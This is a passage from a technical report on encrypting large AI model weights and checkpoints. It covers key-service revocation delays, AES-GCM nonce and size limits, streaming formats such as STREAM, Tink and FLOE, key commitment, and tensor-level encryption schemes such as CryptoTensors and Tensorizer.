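The coordinator then becomes a small key service without an HSM. The KMS checks only the coordinator's permission, so the coordinator has to verify each replica and encrypt the connection to it. An intruder who controls the coordinator can copy every key it holds. If replicas start throughout the day as demand changes, the coordinator either keeps the unwrapped keys in memory constantly or unwraps them again for each group of new replicas. Unwrapping them again is safer and still needs few KMS calls.

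### How long a revoked caller can continue

When a developer withdraws permission to use a root key, the change takes time to spread through the KMS. AWS's *Retiring and revoking grants* says this usually takes less than a few seconds, but can take several minutes. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* says a disabled key version typically remains usable for up to a minute, and for several hours in exceptional cases. To block someone sooner, Google Cloud recommends removing the user's permission, which takes effect within seconds.

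Caching adds to this delay. With a 10-minute cache, a caller who unwraps a key just before the change takes effect can use it for another 10 minutes. The amount the caller can read in that time depends on the method:

| Method | What a revoked caller can still open after the KMS applies the change |
|---|---|
| No cache | Nothing that needs another unwrap |
| Data-key cache | Files whose keys are in the cache, until the age limit |
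| Hierarchical keyring | Any file under the cached branch key, until the time limit |
| S3 bucket key | Files that S3 can decrypt with a bucket key it already holds for that caller, for an unpublished time |
| Coordinator | Files whose keys the caller has received, until its software erases them |

In every case the caller also needs access to the encrypted files, so removing its permission to read the storage bucket is a useful second step, particularly with bucket keys, where S3 does the decrypting.

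Disabling a root key can take much longer to affect an encrypted disk. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that a server unwraps a disk's data key when someone attaches the disk, and keeps the key in dedicated hardware until they detach it. Disabling the root key has no effect on the disk while it is attached. The AWS Security Blog notes that a disk can run this way for months or years without another call to the KMS. If a replica stores its checkpoint on such a disk, the developer has to detach the disk as well as disable the key.

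A time limit on a cached key does not stop an intruder who has already copied the key. A replica that has finished loading no longer needs a key, because the decrypted weights are in its memory. The developer has to shut the replica down to stop it from running the model.

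## Encrypting files too large for one AES-GCM message

Once a server has a readable data key, it has to split the example's 800 GB of weights into several messages, because AES-GCM limits each message to about 68.7 GB. A message is the data that a program encrypts in one call, with one nonce and one tag. The weights need at least 12 messages, but a developer should use far more, because a program can't safely use any part of a message until it has received and checked all of it.

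Software designed for large files splits them into segments of a megabyte or less and encrypts each one as a separate message. An attacker may then be able to reorder or remove segments, and a busy training cluster can produce so many messages that it reaches the limit on how many one key can safely encrypt.

### How AES-GCM works

AES turns one 16-byte block into another under the control of a key. AES-GCM uses AES repeatedly to encrypt longer messages and to compute their tags. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the NIST standard also known as SP 800-38D, sets out the procedure. With the usual 96-bit nonce, it has six steps:

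1. The program joins a 32-bit counter to the nonce to make a 16-byte block. It reserves the block with counter value 1 for the tag.
2. Starting from counter value 2, it encrypts each successive counter block with AES. The outputs form a long string of random-looking bits, the keystream.
3. It combines the keystream with the plaintext by XOR (written ⊕), which flips each plaintext bit wherever the keystream has a 1. The result is the ciphertext.
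4. It encrypts a block of zeros with AES to get a secret value, H.
5. It treats the associated data, the ciphertext and a record of their lengths as a series of blocks X₁ to Xₘ, and computes S = X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H.
6. It XORs S with the encrypted form of the reserved counter block. The result is the tag.

Step 5 evaluates a polynomial at the point H, using a special multiplication for 128-bit blocks. To decrypt, the program generates the same keystream, XORs it with the ciphertext, and recomputes the tag. Someone who changes the ciphertext without knowing H can't work out how the tag should change.

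An attacker can still try to forge a message by guessing. Dworkin describes an attack that succeeds with probability about n/2¹²⁸ against a message of n blocks with a 128-bit tag. That is about 2⁻⁹⁶ for a message of the maximum length and about 2⁻¹¹² for a segment of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes). Both probabilities are tiny, but Dworkin considers the method poorly suited to very long messages because the risk grows with length.

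### How much one key can encrypt

The 32-bit counter limits the length of a message. Of its 2³² values, 1 is used for the tag and 0 is unused, which leaves 2³² − 2 blocks of 16 bytes, or 2³⁶ − 32 bytes. After that, the counter would return to its starting values and the keystream would repeat. Dividing 800 GB by this limit gives 11.6, which is why 12 messages are needed. The full 5.6 TB training checkpoint would need 82.

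If the program picks nonces at random, the number of messages per key is also limited, because two nonces may match. Among q random nonces there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, so the chance of any match is about q²/2⁹⁷. Dworkin requires this chance to be at most 2⁻³², about one in 4 billion, and allows at most 2³² calls per key. The table applies the formula to the example model, with 1 MiB segments.

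| Data encrypted under one key | AES-GCM calls | Chance that two nonces match |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, 800 GB | 763,000 | 2⁻⁵⁸ |
| One full training checkpoint, 5.6 TB | 5.3 million | 2⁻⁵² |
| Hourly full checkpoints for a day | 128 million | 2⁻⁴³ |
| Hourly full checkpoints for 33 days | 4.3 billion (2³²) | 2⁻³³ |

Encrypting the weights once uses less than a five-thousandth of the calls allowed under one key. A training run that saves a full checkpoint every hour under the same key reaches the limit after about 804 saves. With 4 KiB segments, each full checkpoint takes 1.4 billion calls, so the key reaches its limit after three saves. Using a new data key for each checkpoint resets the count.

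Generating nonces with a counter instead of at random avoids this limit. Dworkin suggests using 32 bits of the nonce to identify the device and the other 64 as a counter. But every machine that shares the key then needs its own identifier, and its counter must not return to an earlier value after a power cut. That is hard to guarantee on a training cluster where machines fail every few hours.

The last limit comes from AES. Under one key, AES never encrypts two different blocks to the same output, so keystream blocks from different counter blocks never repeat. A truly random keystream would occasionally repeat a block, so an attacker with enough ciphertext could in theory notice that repeats are missing. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026) gives an upper bound of (s + q + 1)²/2¹²⁹ on the attacker's advantage, where s is the total number of 16-byte blocks and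 q is the number of messages.

A 1 MiB segment contains 2¹⁶ blocks, so s is 2¹⁶ times q and the bound is almost exactly q²/2⁹⁷. The chance of a repeated nonce is the same, so the last column of the table applies to both. Repeated nonces are the tighter constraint for smaller segments, but the number of blocks becomes the tighter constraint for segments above 1 MiB.

However, a repeated nonce can expose whole segments, while missing repeats reveal almost nothing. In *Planned revision of NIST SP 800-38D*, a forum discussion that Dworkin opened in 2025, John Preuß Mattsson of Ericsson estimated how much plaintext an attacker could theoretically recover from missing repeats. By Mattsson's formula, the example's 800 GB would leak about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits.

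Mattsson recommended a limit of 2⁵⁹ blocks per key, which France's cybersecurity agency already uses. That is enough for 1.6 million full checkpoints, more than any developer will save of one model. The 2007 standard suggests a limit of 2⁶⁴ blocks, but at that point Günther and colleagues' bound reaches one half and offers no useful assurance.

### What a repeated nonce reveals

Two segments encrypted with the same key and nonce have the same keystream. If a thief XORs the two ciphertexts, the keystream cancels out and leaves the XOR of the two sets of weights. This shows where the weights differ. If the thief also has one segment in plaintext, perhaps because the company later published that model, XORing it with that result recovers the other segment completely.

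The tags are also affected, because each is a polynomial in H XORed with the encrypted reserved counter block, which is now the same for both. XORing the two tags cancels that block and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. Dworkin warns that an attacker is then likely to find H, which is the same for every message under that key. The attacker can then alter the ciphertext of any genuine message and compute a valid tag for it. Other segments stay confidential, but their tags no longer show whether they have been altered.

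Random nonces can repeat far more often than the formula predicts if the random number generator fails. *Random-Access Authenticated Encryption* (Sullivan, 2026) gives the example of a virtual machine restored from a snapshot. The restored machine has the same internal state as before, so it may produce the same "random" numbers again. If the snapshot also contains a data key, the machine can encrypt new weights with a key and nonce it has already used. Sullivan's proposed format includes an option that mixes a hash of each segment into its nonce, so that different weights get different nonces even if the random numbers repeat.

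Another remedy is AES-GCM-SIV, a related method that tolerates repeated nonces. According to the IRTF, the internet research body that published it, encryption takes two passes over the data and runs at about two-thirds the speed of AES-GCM. Decryption is within 5% of AES-GCM's speed, and decryption speed matters more than encryption speed for a model that a developer saves once and loads thousands of times.

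### Why software must check the tag first

In counter-mode encryption, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. One bit of a 16-bit weight is its sign, so someone who can write to the storage bucket and knows where a tensor is stored could reverse the sign of any weight in it without knowing the key or the weight's value. The decrypting program can detect this change only by checking the authentication tag.

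Dworkin's decryption procedure returns the plaintext only if the tag matches, and otherwise returns an error. Software that passes weights to the GPU while it is still decrypting the message breaks this rule, and may run a model that an attacker has altered. Günther and colleagues point out that counter mode also can't guarantee confidentiality against an active attacker once integrity is lost. An attacker who can alter weights and watch how the model's answers change may learn something about the weights.

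Obeying the rule takes memory. *Fast Lightweight Online Encryption (FLOE)*, an encryption format specification from the cloud data company Snowflake, gives the example of a 2 GB file that needs 2 GB of memory just to hold data the program can't use yet. A message of the maximum length would need 68.7 GB, and a program would still have to process the whole message to read one small tensor.

A program could save memory by reading the file twice, once to check the tag and once to decrypt. That doubles the reading, and an attacker who controls the storage could change the file between the two reads.

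### Attacks on segmented files

With 1 MiB segments, a program needs to hold only one segment at a time before releasing it. But a valid tag proves only that someone with the key encrypted that segment. If the segments have nothing else to tie them together, an attacker who can edit the file has several options:

- **Reordering.** Swapping two segments puts weights from one layer into another.
- **Dropping or copying.** Removing a segment from the middle moves all later weights out of place, and the attacker can hide the gap by repeating another segment.
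- **Truncation.** Cutting off the end leaves a shorter file in which every tag is valid.
- **Splicing.** If two checkpoints share a key, a segment from the older one can replace its counterpart in the newer one.

A safetensors header lists where each tensor should end, which gives some protection against truncation. Optimizer files in other formats may lack this protection, and no header of this kind protects against swapping two segments of equal size. A secure format therefore has to authenticate each segment's position, mark the last segment, and bind all the segments to one file.

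### STREAM and Tink

STREAM, which Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues published in 2015, uses the nonce to detect reordering and truncation. Each segment's nonce consists of a value for the whole file, the segment's number, and a bit that is 1 only for the last segment. A program that expects segment 7 builds the nonce for segment 7, so if an attacker has put segment 9 there, the tag doesn't match. If the attacker has cut off the end of the file, the new last segment fails because it was encrypted with that bit of the nonce set to 0.

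STREAM encrypts every segment directly with the key it receives. This is safe if each file has its own data key. If many files share a key, each file needs a different value in its nonces, and the nonce has little room for one. Suppose the segment number and end marker take up 5 of the nonce's 12 bytes, leaving 7 for a random file value. The chance of a repeat passes 2⁻³² after about 5,800 files. A developer who saved 160 files an hour would reach that number in a day and a half.

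Google's Tink, an open-source encryption library, has a streaming format based on STREAM that solves this problem by deriving a new key for every file. Tink computes this key from the data key, a random 16-byte salt and any associated data. It also picks a random 7-byte prefix for the file. Each segment's nonce consists of this prefix, the segment number and the end marker. Two files would clash only if both the derived key and the prefix repeated. Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* says that one key can therefore protect at least 2⁶⁴ files.

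Tink derives each file's key using the associated data, so a program that supplies the wrong associated data can't decrypt the file. Tink doesn't accept separate associated data for each segment.

Google offers segments of 1 MB or 4 KB and allows up to 2³² of them in a file. It gives the maximum file size as about 2⁵¹ bytes, although 2³² segments of 1 MB total 2⁵² bytes, or 4.5 petabytes. Even 2⁵¹ bytes is 400 times the size of the full training checkpoint.

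The Tink variant Google recommends for most uses has 128-bit keys. Günther and colleagues estimate that 2⁸⁰ AES operations, which could cost less than $1 million in 2025, would give an attacker about a one in 2⁴⁸ chance of finding such a key. Those are still poor odds, but Tink also has a 256-bit variant, and a developer whose weights must stay secret for decades has little reason not to use it.

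### FLOE and the FIPS nonce rules

Some customers, particularly government agencies, require cryptography validated under FIPS 140. *Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption* (Fábrega, Len et al.) argues that neither STREAM nor Tink can meet this requirement. Guidance for the current version, FIPS 140-3, allows only a few ways of choosing a nonce for AES-GCM. The simplest is to take 96 bits from a validated random number generator. Nonces may also combine fixed parts with a counter, but only in a prescribed structure that STREAM and Tink don't follow.

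SP 800-38D itself looks more lenient. It lets the fixed part of a nonce consist of arbitrary bits when a fresh key serves a single session, which is close to what Tink does for each file. But a developer seeking validation must also satisfy the narrower guidance. Fábrega and colleagues note that many validated products generate the nonce themselves and don't accept one from the caller. A program can't build STREAM or Tink on those products, even if the rules permit it.

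One approach is to give each segment a random nonce and authenticate its position some other way. Apache Iceberg, a format for very large data tables, uses a random 96-bit nonce for each block it encrypts. However, if one key encrypts all the segments, the limit of 2³² calls applies again.

FLOE, which Fábrega and colleagues designed with Snowflake, combines random nonces with regular changes of key. It encrypts a file as follows:

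1. The software generates a random value for the file. *floe-rs 0.1.0*, an implementation in the Rust programming language, uses 32 bytes.
2. It combines this value with the data key and any associated data to compute a message key and a 32-byte header tag. It stores the random value and the header tag at the start of the file.
3. From the message key, it derives a segment key for each group of 2²⁰ (about a million) consecutive segments.
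4. It encrypts each segment with AES-GCM under its group's key and a new random nonce. The segment's number and end marker go in as associated data.
5. It stores each segment with its nonce, its tag and a 4-byte marker.

The three formats compare as follows:

| | STREAM | Tink with AES-GCM | FLOE with AES-GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that encrypts the segments | The data key | One derived key per file | One derived key per 2²⁰ segments |
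| Nonce | File value, segment number, end marker | 7 random bytes per file, segment number, end marker | 12 random bytes per segment |
| Where the position is authenticated | Nonce | Nonce | Associated data |
| Most segments in a file | Depends on the space for the number | 2³² | 2⁴⁰ |

Stored as one file with 1 MiB segments, the example's 800 GB of weights would need one segment key, and the 5.6 TB checkpoint would need six. To derive the key for a given segment, the software sets the last 20 bits of the segment number to zero and uses the result in the derivation, so any machine with the message key can derive the segment key.

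Someone who steals a message key can open one file but learns nothing about the data key or any other file. Fábrega and colleagues suggest that an isolated module could therefore perform the steps that use the data key. A server loading a shard would then receive only that shard's message key.

### How FLOE reaches 2⁶⁵ bytes

Changing segment keys regularly raises the amount of data that one data key can protect. With 1 MiB segments, each segment key covers 2²⁰ segments of 2²⁰ bytes, or 2⁴⁰ bytes. The chance that two of its 2²⁰ nonces match is about 2⁴⁰/2⁹⁷, or 2⁻⁵⁷. Encrypting Q bytes takes Q/2⁴⁰ segment keys, so the total chance of a repeated nonce is about Q/2⁹⁷. This reaches 2⁻³² when Q is 2⁶⁵ bytes.

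Fábrega and colleagues calculate that the block-collision bound adds only about 3% to this risk, and they give the limit as about 2⁶⁵ bytes, or 32 exabytes. Under Günther and colleagues' formula, however, the two risks are equal when segments are 1 MiB, which would halve the limit to 2⁶⁴ bytes. Even then, one data key would last more than 370 years at 5.6 TB an hour, compared with 33 days for AES-GCM with random nonces and the same segment size. Few developers need the full allowance, since they can ask the key management service for another data key, but such a high limit means nobody has to count the calls that thousands of machines make.

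Fábrega and colleagues measured FLOE's speed by encrypting 1 GB messages on an Apple laptop with an M1 Pro processor. The speed axis of their plot ends at 7,000 MB per second, so the laptop would need at least about two minutes to encrypt the example's 800 GB. Using a new key for every segment noticeably slowed encryption at every segment size they tested. With 4 KB segments, this requires 262,144 key derivations per message. Keeping each key for 32 segments cut the number to 8,192, and key derivation then took little time compared with the encryption itself.

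FLOE is still new. Snowflake says it uses the format in its own client software and that nobody has found a security flaw in the design. But Snowflake describes its published reference code as teaching material, with no guarantee that it is fit for production. A developer who doesn't need FIPS validation may reasonably prefer Tink, whose format has had independent security analysis since 2020.

### Reading part of an encrypted file

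A program that loads a model across several GPUs often needs only some of the tensors in a file. In all three formats, segments have a fixed size, so the program can calculate which segments contain those tensors. With Tink's 1 MB segments, each holds 1,048,560 bytes of weights and a 16-byte tag. A tensor that starts 3 billion bytes into a shard begins in segment 2,861, counting from zero and ignoring the short file header. The program fetches that segment, builds its nonce and decrypts it without reading the earlier ones.

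STREAM seems to let a program read segment 1,000 without first verifying segments 0 to 999. The nonce depends only on the file value, the segment number and the end marker, and Fábrega and colleagues cite a proof that STREAM remains secure when a program decrypts segments in any order. Sullivan writes that the program has to verify the earlier segments first, which seems to be a mistake.

It was less clear whether several machines could safely encrypt segments out of order. Fábrega and colleagues constructed an artificial format that is secure if the software encrypts segments in sequence, but not if an attacker can obtain segment 8 before segment 7. They proved that STREAM doesn't have this weakness and argued that Tink's design doesn't either. A cluster can therefore divide a large shard among many processors, as long as no two of them encrypt different data for the same position.

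The choice of segment size depends on what the program reads:

| | 4 KB segments | 1 MB segments |
|---|---|---|
| Segments to decrypt for an 8 KB tensor | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Weights decrypted for that tensor | Up to 16 KB | Up to 2 MB |
| Tags for 800 GB of weights | 3.1 GB | 12 MB |

Most of a model's data is in large tensors. The tensor that Zhu and colleagues timed is about 311 MB (151,936 × 1,024 numbers of 2 bytes each). It would occupy at most 298 segments of 1 MiB, so the program would decrypt less than 1% more data than it needed. Larger segments are therefore better for most checkpoints.

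Partial reading weakens the protection against truncation. A program that reads only segments 10 to 20 can verify each of them but can't detect that segment 4,000 is missing. The documentation of *floe-rs 0.1.0* warns that its random-access functions don't directly protect against truncation. A program that needs assurance about the whole file should also read the last segment, check its end marker, and confirm that it has every earlier segment.

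Changing part of an encrypted file is harder than reading part of it. Google says that a Tink user must re-encrypt the whole file to change any of it, because encrypting new data at an old position would reuse the nonce. Allowing edits would also let an attacker restore an earlier version of a single segment. Sullivan's format permits edits and detects restored segments by storing a check value for the whole file. The software computes this value by applying a keyed function to each segment's number and tag, then XORing the results. Training software normally writes a complete new checkpoint each time, so few developers will need to edit an encrypted one.

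### Key commitment

A valid AES-GCM tag doesn't guarantee that an encrypted file opens under only one key. Someone who knows two keys can build a single ciphertext that decrypts without error under both, giving different contents with each.

The tag is computed from a polynomial, so the attacker can write an expression for the ciphertext's tag under each key and set the two equal. Leaving one 16-byte block of the ciphertext free gives a simple equation with one unknown, which the attacker solves to find that block. For every other block, the attacker can choose the contents under only one of the keys, and decrypting with the other key produces noise. The attacker therefore has to arrange the file so that a program reading either version skips the parts meant for the other.

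An employee could use such a file to get around a review. Suppose the employee uploads it as a checkpoint, and a colleague decrypts it, tests the model and approves it. The employee then replaces the wrapped data key with a second one. The ciphertext is unchanged, so a checksum of the encrypted file still matches, but servers that load the file now get different weights. The encryption context doesn't prevent this if the employee is allowed to request data keys with the right labels.

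AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025) reported this weakness in six of Amazon's own libraries for encrypting files before upload. It arose when a customer kept the wrapped data key in a separate "instruction file" instead of in the stored object's metadata. According to *CVE-2025-14763* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, a user with write access to the bucket could then supply a new wrapped key that decrypted the file to different contents. INCIBE rates the flaw as medium severity. OSV's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client for Java has a Key Commitment Issue* (2025) rates the effect on integrity as high and on confidentiality as none, so the flaw could help an attacker replace model weights but not steal them.

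AWS fixed the problem by adding key commitment, which ties the ciphertext to one data key. It released the fix in two stages so that customers could first install versions that read the new files, then versions that also write them. AWS knows of no workaround for customers who don't upgrade.

Formats differ in whether they provide key commitment:

- **STREAM** has it only if the underlying encryption method does. AES-GCM and the popular alternative ChaCha20-Poly1305 do not.
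- **Tink** lacks it with AES-GCM. Its other option, which combines AES in counter mode with a separate HMAC tag, has it, according to Fábrega and colleagues.
- **FLOE** has it even with AES-GCM. Software recomputes the 32-byte header tag before decrypting anything and rejects the file if the data key, the random value or the associated data is wrong.
- **Sullivan's format** stores a similar value at the start of the file. IETF's *SEAL* (2026), a draft that builds on it, lists AES-GCM itself as non-committing.

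FLOE leaves a small gap, because someone who knows the key could build one segment that is valid at two positions in a file. Fábrega and colleagues say that adding 9 bytes to each segment would close it. That would add about 7 MB to the example's weights.

### NIST's revision of the standard

NIST announced in March 2024 that it would revise SP 800-38D. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) explained that participants at two workshops had called the limit of 2³² random nonces a significant problem. NIST proposed two solutions and asked whether to pursue one or both.

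One approach was to derive a new key and nonce from a longer random nonce, then use ordinary AES-GCM. NIST listed several existing designs, including XAES-256-GCM and DNDK-GCM. XAES-256-GCM takes a 192-bit nonce, derives a new AES key from half of it, and uses the other half as the AES-GCM nonce. A repeat would require all 192 bits to match. NIST thought it could probably approve such a method quickly. The benefit for files is limited, however, because each AES-GCM message can still hold at most 68.7 GB. A developer would still have to split a larger file and protect the order of its parts. Fábrega and colleagues say that the FIPS rules on key derivation currently exclude the DNDK approach.

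The other solution was to use a cipher with larger blocks. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (1 June 2026) builds on this idea by proposing wGCM, which would use Rijndael-256, a relative of AES with 256-bit blocks. Each counter block would contain a 192-bit nonce and a 64-bit counter. NIST suggests a limit of 2⁶⁴ calls per key, which would keep the chance of a repeated random nonce below 2⁻⁶⁴.

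In its comments on the first call, which Mattsson posted in the forum discussion, Ericsson opposed extending the existing design to any new cipher, citing that design's weaknesses. The company wanted NIST to adopt a different method with stronger tags and to forbid random nonces under a fixed key.

Comments on the second call closed on 31 July 2026. When NIST issued the call, it had not written a draft standard and was still asking basic questions, such as how long the tags should be and which polynomial method should compute them. So a developer choosing a format now can't rely on wGCM.

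Checkpoints would still need segments even if wGCM were finished. Its 64-bit counter allows a message much longer than any checkpoint, but software would have to check the tag at the end of the message before using the first weight. The only firm change to ordinary AES-GCM is the removal of tags shorter than 96 bits, which doesn't affect checkpoints stored in Tink or FLOE because they use 128-bit tags.

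## One key per checkpoint, file, shard or tensor

A developer encrypting the example's 800 GB of weights must decide how many data keys to use. In a published model, each file is one shard, while a training job saves at least one file per GPU worker, as PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) describes. The table is based on assumed values of 160 published files, 512 workers, 1,000 tensors and 167 bytes per wrapped key, the size in AWS's sample response.

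| One data key for each | Keys | Wrapped keys to store | KMS calls if one server loads everything | Weights that one leaked key opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 | 167 bytes | 1 | 800 GB |
| Published file | 160 | 27 KB | 160 | 5 GB |
| Worker's shard | 512 | 86 KB | 512 | 1.6 GB |
| Tensor | 1,000 | 167 KB | 1,000 | 0.8 GB on average |

Even 1,000 wrapped keys take up a tiny fraction of the checkpoint, so storage space is no reason to prefer fewer keys. The number of calls to unwrap keys matters more, and it depends on how the machines divide the model. If 512 workers each reload the shard they saved, they make 512 calls whether they share one key or have one each. But if the job splits every matrix among all the workers and each tensor has its own key, every worker needs all 1,000 keys. This takes 512,000 calls, or 51 seconds at AWS's limit of 10,000 a second.

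All four choices allow partial loading, because a program can decrypt individual segments of a file. They differ in how much else the program's keys let it read. To open one 8 KB tensor, it might receive a key to the whole checkpoint, to 5 GB of it, or to that tensor alone. If the tensor is split across several worker shards, the program needs the key to each.

### Whether more keys limit the damage

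Tensor keys give the thousandfold reduction in damage shown in the table's last column only if a thief gets a single key. A server that runs the whole model has to decrypt every tensor, so it needs permission to unwrap every key. An intruder who controls the server has the same permission, and 1,000 unwrapped keys take up only 32 KB.

Using more keys helps a little when a leak is partial. Suppose the loading software erases each key after use and crashes halfway through, leaving the contents of its memory on disk. With one key per file, the disk may contain a key to 5 GB of weights instead of 800 GB. But it may also contain all the weights that the software had already decrypted.

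Multiple keys help most when different callers may unwrap different keys. For example, if a model runs on eight servers, each holding an eighth of the layers, the developer could use eight data keys and let each server unwrap only its own. An intruder on one server would then get 100 GB of weights, which isn't a working model. Giving each tensor its own key would add nothing here, because each server needs every tensor in its layers.

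This protection fails if all eight servers use the same account, since each can then unwrap every key. It also fails if the servers pass weights to one another. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* describes an option in which each worker reads part of a checkpoint from storage and exchanges it with other workers. This avoids repeated reads when several workers need the same weights, but it gives machines decrypted weights whose keys they never unwrapped.

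Separate keys also suit adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a base model to change its behavior. A company might license a medical adapter to one customer and a legal adapter to another for use with the same base model. If each adapter has its own key, neither customer can decrypt the other's. The sample commands in *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*, a guide for the model-serving program vLLM, save an adapter in the same directory as its base model. If a developer grants access by directory, anyone who can read the base model's files can also read the adapter's, so the adapter needs its own key to stay private. Once a customer has decrypted an adapter on their own machine, though, withdrawing the key doesn't remove their copy.

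*Parquet Modular Encryption*, the specification for encrypting Apache Parquet files, already allows a different key for each column of a data table, so a company can let more people read job titles than salaries. According to sample code from Apache Arrow, a related software project, once a developer sets keys for particular columns, the software leaves any column without a key unencrypted. Tensor encryption software that works from a list of names can likewise leave a tensor unencrypted if the developer forgets to list it.

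A third use is deleting single checkpoints. If a month of hourly checkpoints share a data key, destroying that key makes all of them unreadable. One key per checkpoint solves this, and file or tensor keys offer no further advantage. But a wrapped data key is usually stored beside its file, so backups contain it too. Instead of deleting every copy, it is easier to give each checkpoint its own wrapping key, keep that key in one well-controlled place, and delete it there.

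### CryptoTensors

*CryptoTensors*, the file format that Zhu and colleagues proposed in December 2025, uses the finest of the four divisions. The software encrypts each tensor with its own random key and a unique nonce, then wraps that key under a master key. The ordinary safetensors header stays readable and gains four fields:

- where to find the master key and the signing key, such as a local file or a network address;
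- each encrypted tensor's wrapped key, nonces and tags;
- the access policy, which sets the conditions for loading the model;
- a digital signature over the whole header.

The nonces and tags are in the header, so every encrypted tensor keeps its original length and relative position. A program that supports only safetensors can therefore open the file, but it will read meaningless numbers.

To load a model, the software first checks the header's signature and the local part of the policy. It then sends the header to a key broker, a network service that releases keys to machines that meet set conditions. It can also send measurements of the machine, such as a device identifier or an attestation report. The broker checks the signature and its own part of the policy. If both pass, it returns the master key, which the software uses to unwrap the tensor keys.

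The master key therefore leaves the broker's protection and sits in the memory of an ordinary server. An intruder who copies it there can unwrap every tensor key, so 707 tensor keys give no more protection against that intruder than one would. If several models share a master key, the intruder can decrypt all of them.

The alternative is to keep the master key in an HSM and have the key service unwrap each tensor's key, but loading that model would then take 707 calls instead of one. A reasonable compromise is to give each checkpoint its own master key, wrapped by a root key that stays in an HSM. The intruder could then open only the checkpoints whose master keys the server had received.

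The local policy protects less than the broker's, because an intruder who controls the loading software can skip it. The signature may also fail to protect the header, because the software uses information in the header to find the signing key. If it accepts any key the header points to, an attacker can write a new header and sign it with their own key. The developer should therefore hardcode the list of trusted signing keys in the loading software.

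### Why encrypted models loaded slowly

Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six Qwen3 models, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. They ran each test 20 times on a server with 512 GB of memory. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, has about 66 GB of weights in 707 tensors. Encrypting them all added 178 KB to the file, or about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor. The effect on speed was much larger:

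| Qwen3-32B | Plain safetensors | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Save with PyTorch | 77 s | 150 s |
| Save with NumPy | 76 s | 139 s |
| Load with NumPy | 41 s | 95 s |
| Load with PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95 s |
| Load into Hugging Face's Transformers | 21 s | 108 s |
| Load into vLLM | 7.6 s | 112 s |

NumPy, a numerical computing library, gives a fairer comparison for loading than PyTorch does. PyTorch can use an unencrypted file's contents almost directly, without first copying them, so its 1.6-second load time leaves out most of the work that encrypted loading requires. Once a model had loaded, encryption made no noticeable difference to how fast it produced text.

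Copying data in memory accounted for most of the added time. When the researchers saved a single tensor of about 300 MiB, encryption added 0.21 seconds, of which copying took 0.17 and encrypting less than 0.05. The software encrypts a copy so that it doesn't overwrite weights a program may still be using. When the same tensor was loaded, copying the encrypted data into a buffer took 0.19 seconds, decrypting it took 0.06, and copying the result into a form that Python programs can use took 0.17. At its peak, the process needed nearly 900 MiB of memory, about three times the tensor's size.

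At the measured speed, decryption accounts for about 12 of the 95 seconds that Qwen3-32B took to load. If loading time grew in proportion to size, one server would take about 19 minutes to load the example's 800 GB, with decryption taking less than two and a half of them. Better software could eliminate much of the remaining time.

The tests probably exaggerate the relative slowdown from encryption. The files were on a 7,200 rpm hard disk, but loading 66 GB in 41 seconds means reading 1.6 GB a second, several times what such a disk can deliver. The operating system had almost certainly kept the files in memory from earlier runs. A server reading a model from disk for the first time would take longer with or without encryption, so encryption would add a smaller percentage to the loading time.

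A later open-source library based on the paper, also named CryptoTensors, removes one of the copies by letting Python programs use the decrypted data in place. It can also divide each tensor into 2 MiB segments and re-wrap the tensor keys under a new master key. A developer shouldn't rely on the library to hide the names and shapes of tensors, because its format description shows a readable header, even though the master key encrypts the entire header according to the library's notes.

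Zhu and colleagues also let a developer encrypt only some tensors. In their test on Qwen3-8B, encrypting a random tenth of the tensors added about 5% to the saving time. They suggest protecting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts of a model, and cite research suggesting that a small share of the weights matters most. But they measured only time and memory, and did not test how much of the model's ability a thief could recover from the unencrypted tensors. Partial encryption makes sense if those tensors come from a model that anyone can download, but a developer who trained the whole model would leave most of it exposed to theft.

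### Tensorizer

*Tensorizer*, from the GPU rental company CoreWeave, describes a simpler approach, in which software stores a model in a single file in CoreWeave's own format and streams it to the GPU in chunks. The software encrypts each chunk separately with a modified version of XSalsa20-Poly1305, an authenticated encryption method, and spreads the work over several processor cores.

The sample code for CoreWeave's *tensorizer* generates one random key for the whole model and writes it, unencrypted, to "tensor.key". That is convenient for a demonstration, but a developer with a private model should have a key service wrap the key.

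| | CryptoTensors | Tensorizer |
|---|---|---|
| Data keys | One per tensor | One per model file in the sample code |
| Tensor names and shapes | Readable, but signed | Readable and not authenticated |
| Reordered data | Detected | Not detected |
| Key that opens the whole file | Master key, from a broker or a local file | Data key, which the developer must store |

Tensorizer's use of one key matters less than its weaker detection of changes, since the loading server ends up with access to the whole model in both designs. CoreWeave warns that Tensorizer doesn't authenticate tensor names, types or shapes, and doesn't protect against reordering or truncating chunks. An attacker who can edit the file might therefore swap two matrices of the same size from different layers without detection. CryptoTensors gives each tensor its own key, so swapping the encrypted data makes decryption fail, and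 swapping the header entries breaks the signature.

### Deriving many keys from one

A developer can have separate keys for 1,000 tensors without storing 1,000 wrapped keys or making 1,000 calls. The server unwraps one data key and computes the others from it. NIST's standard methods, which Chen sets out in *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions*, include HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short output that looks random to anyone without the key. For each tensor, the server could compute:

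subkey = HMAC(data key, checkpoint identifier ‖ tensor name)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of text. The common SHA-256 version of HMAC outputs 32 bytes, the length of a 256-bit AES key. Any machine with the data key can repeat the calculation. Someone who steals one subkey can't feasibly recover the data key or compute other tensors' subkeys.

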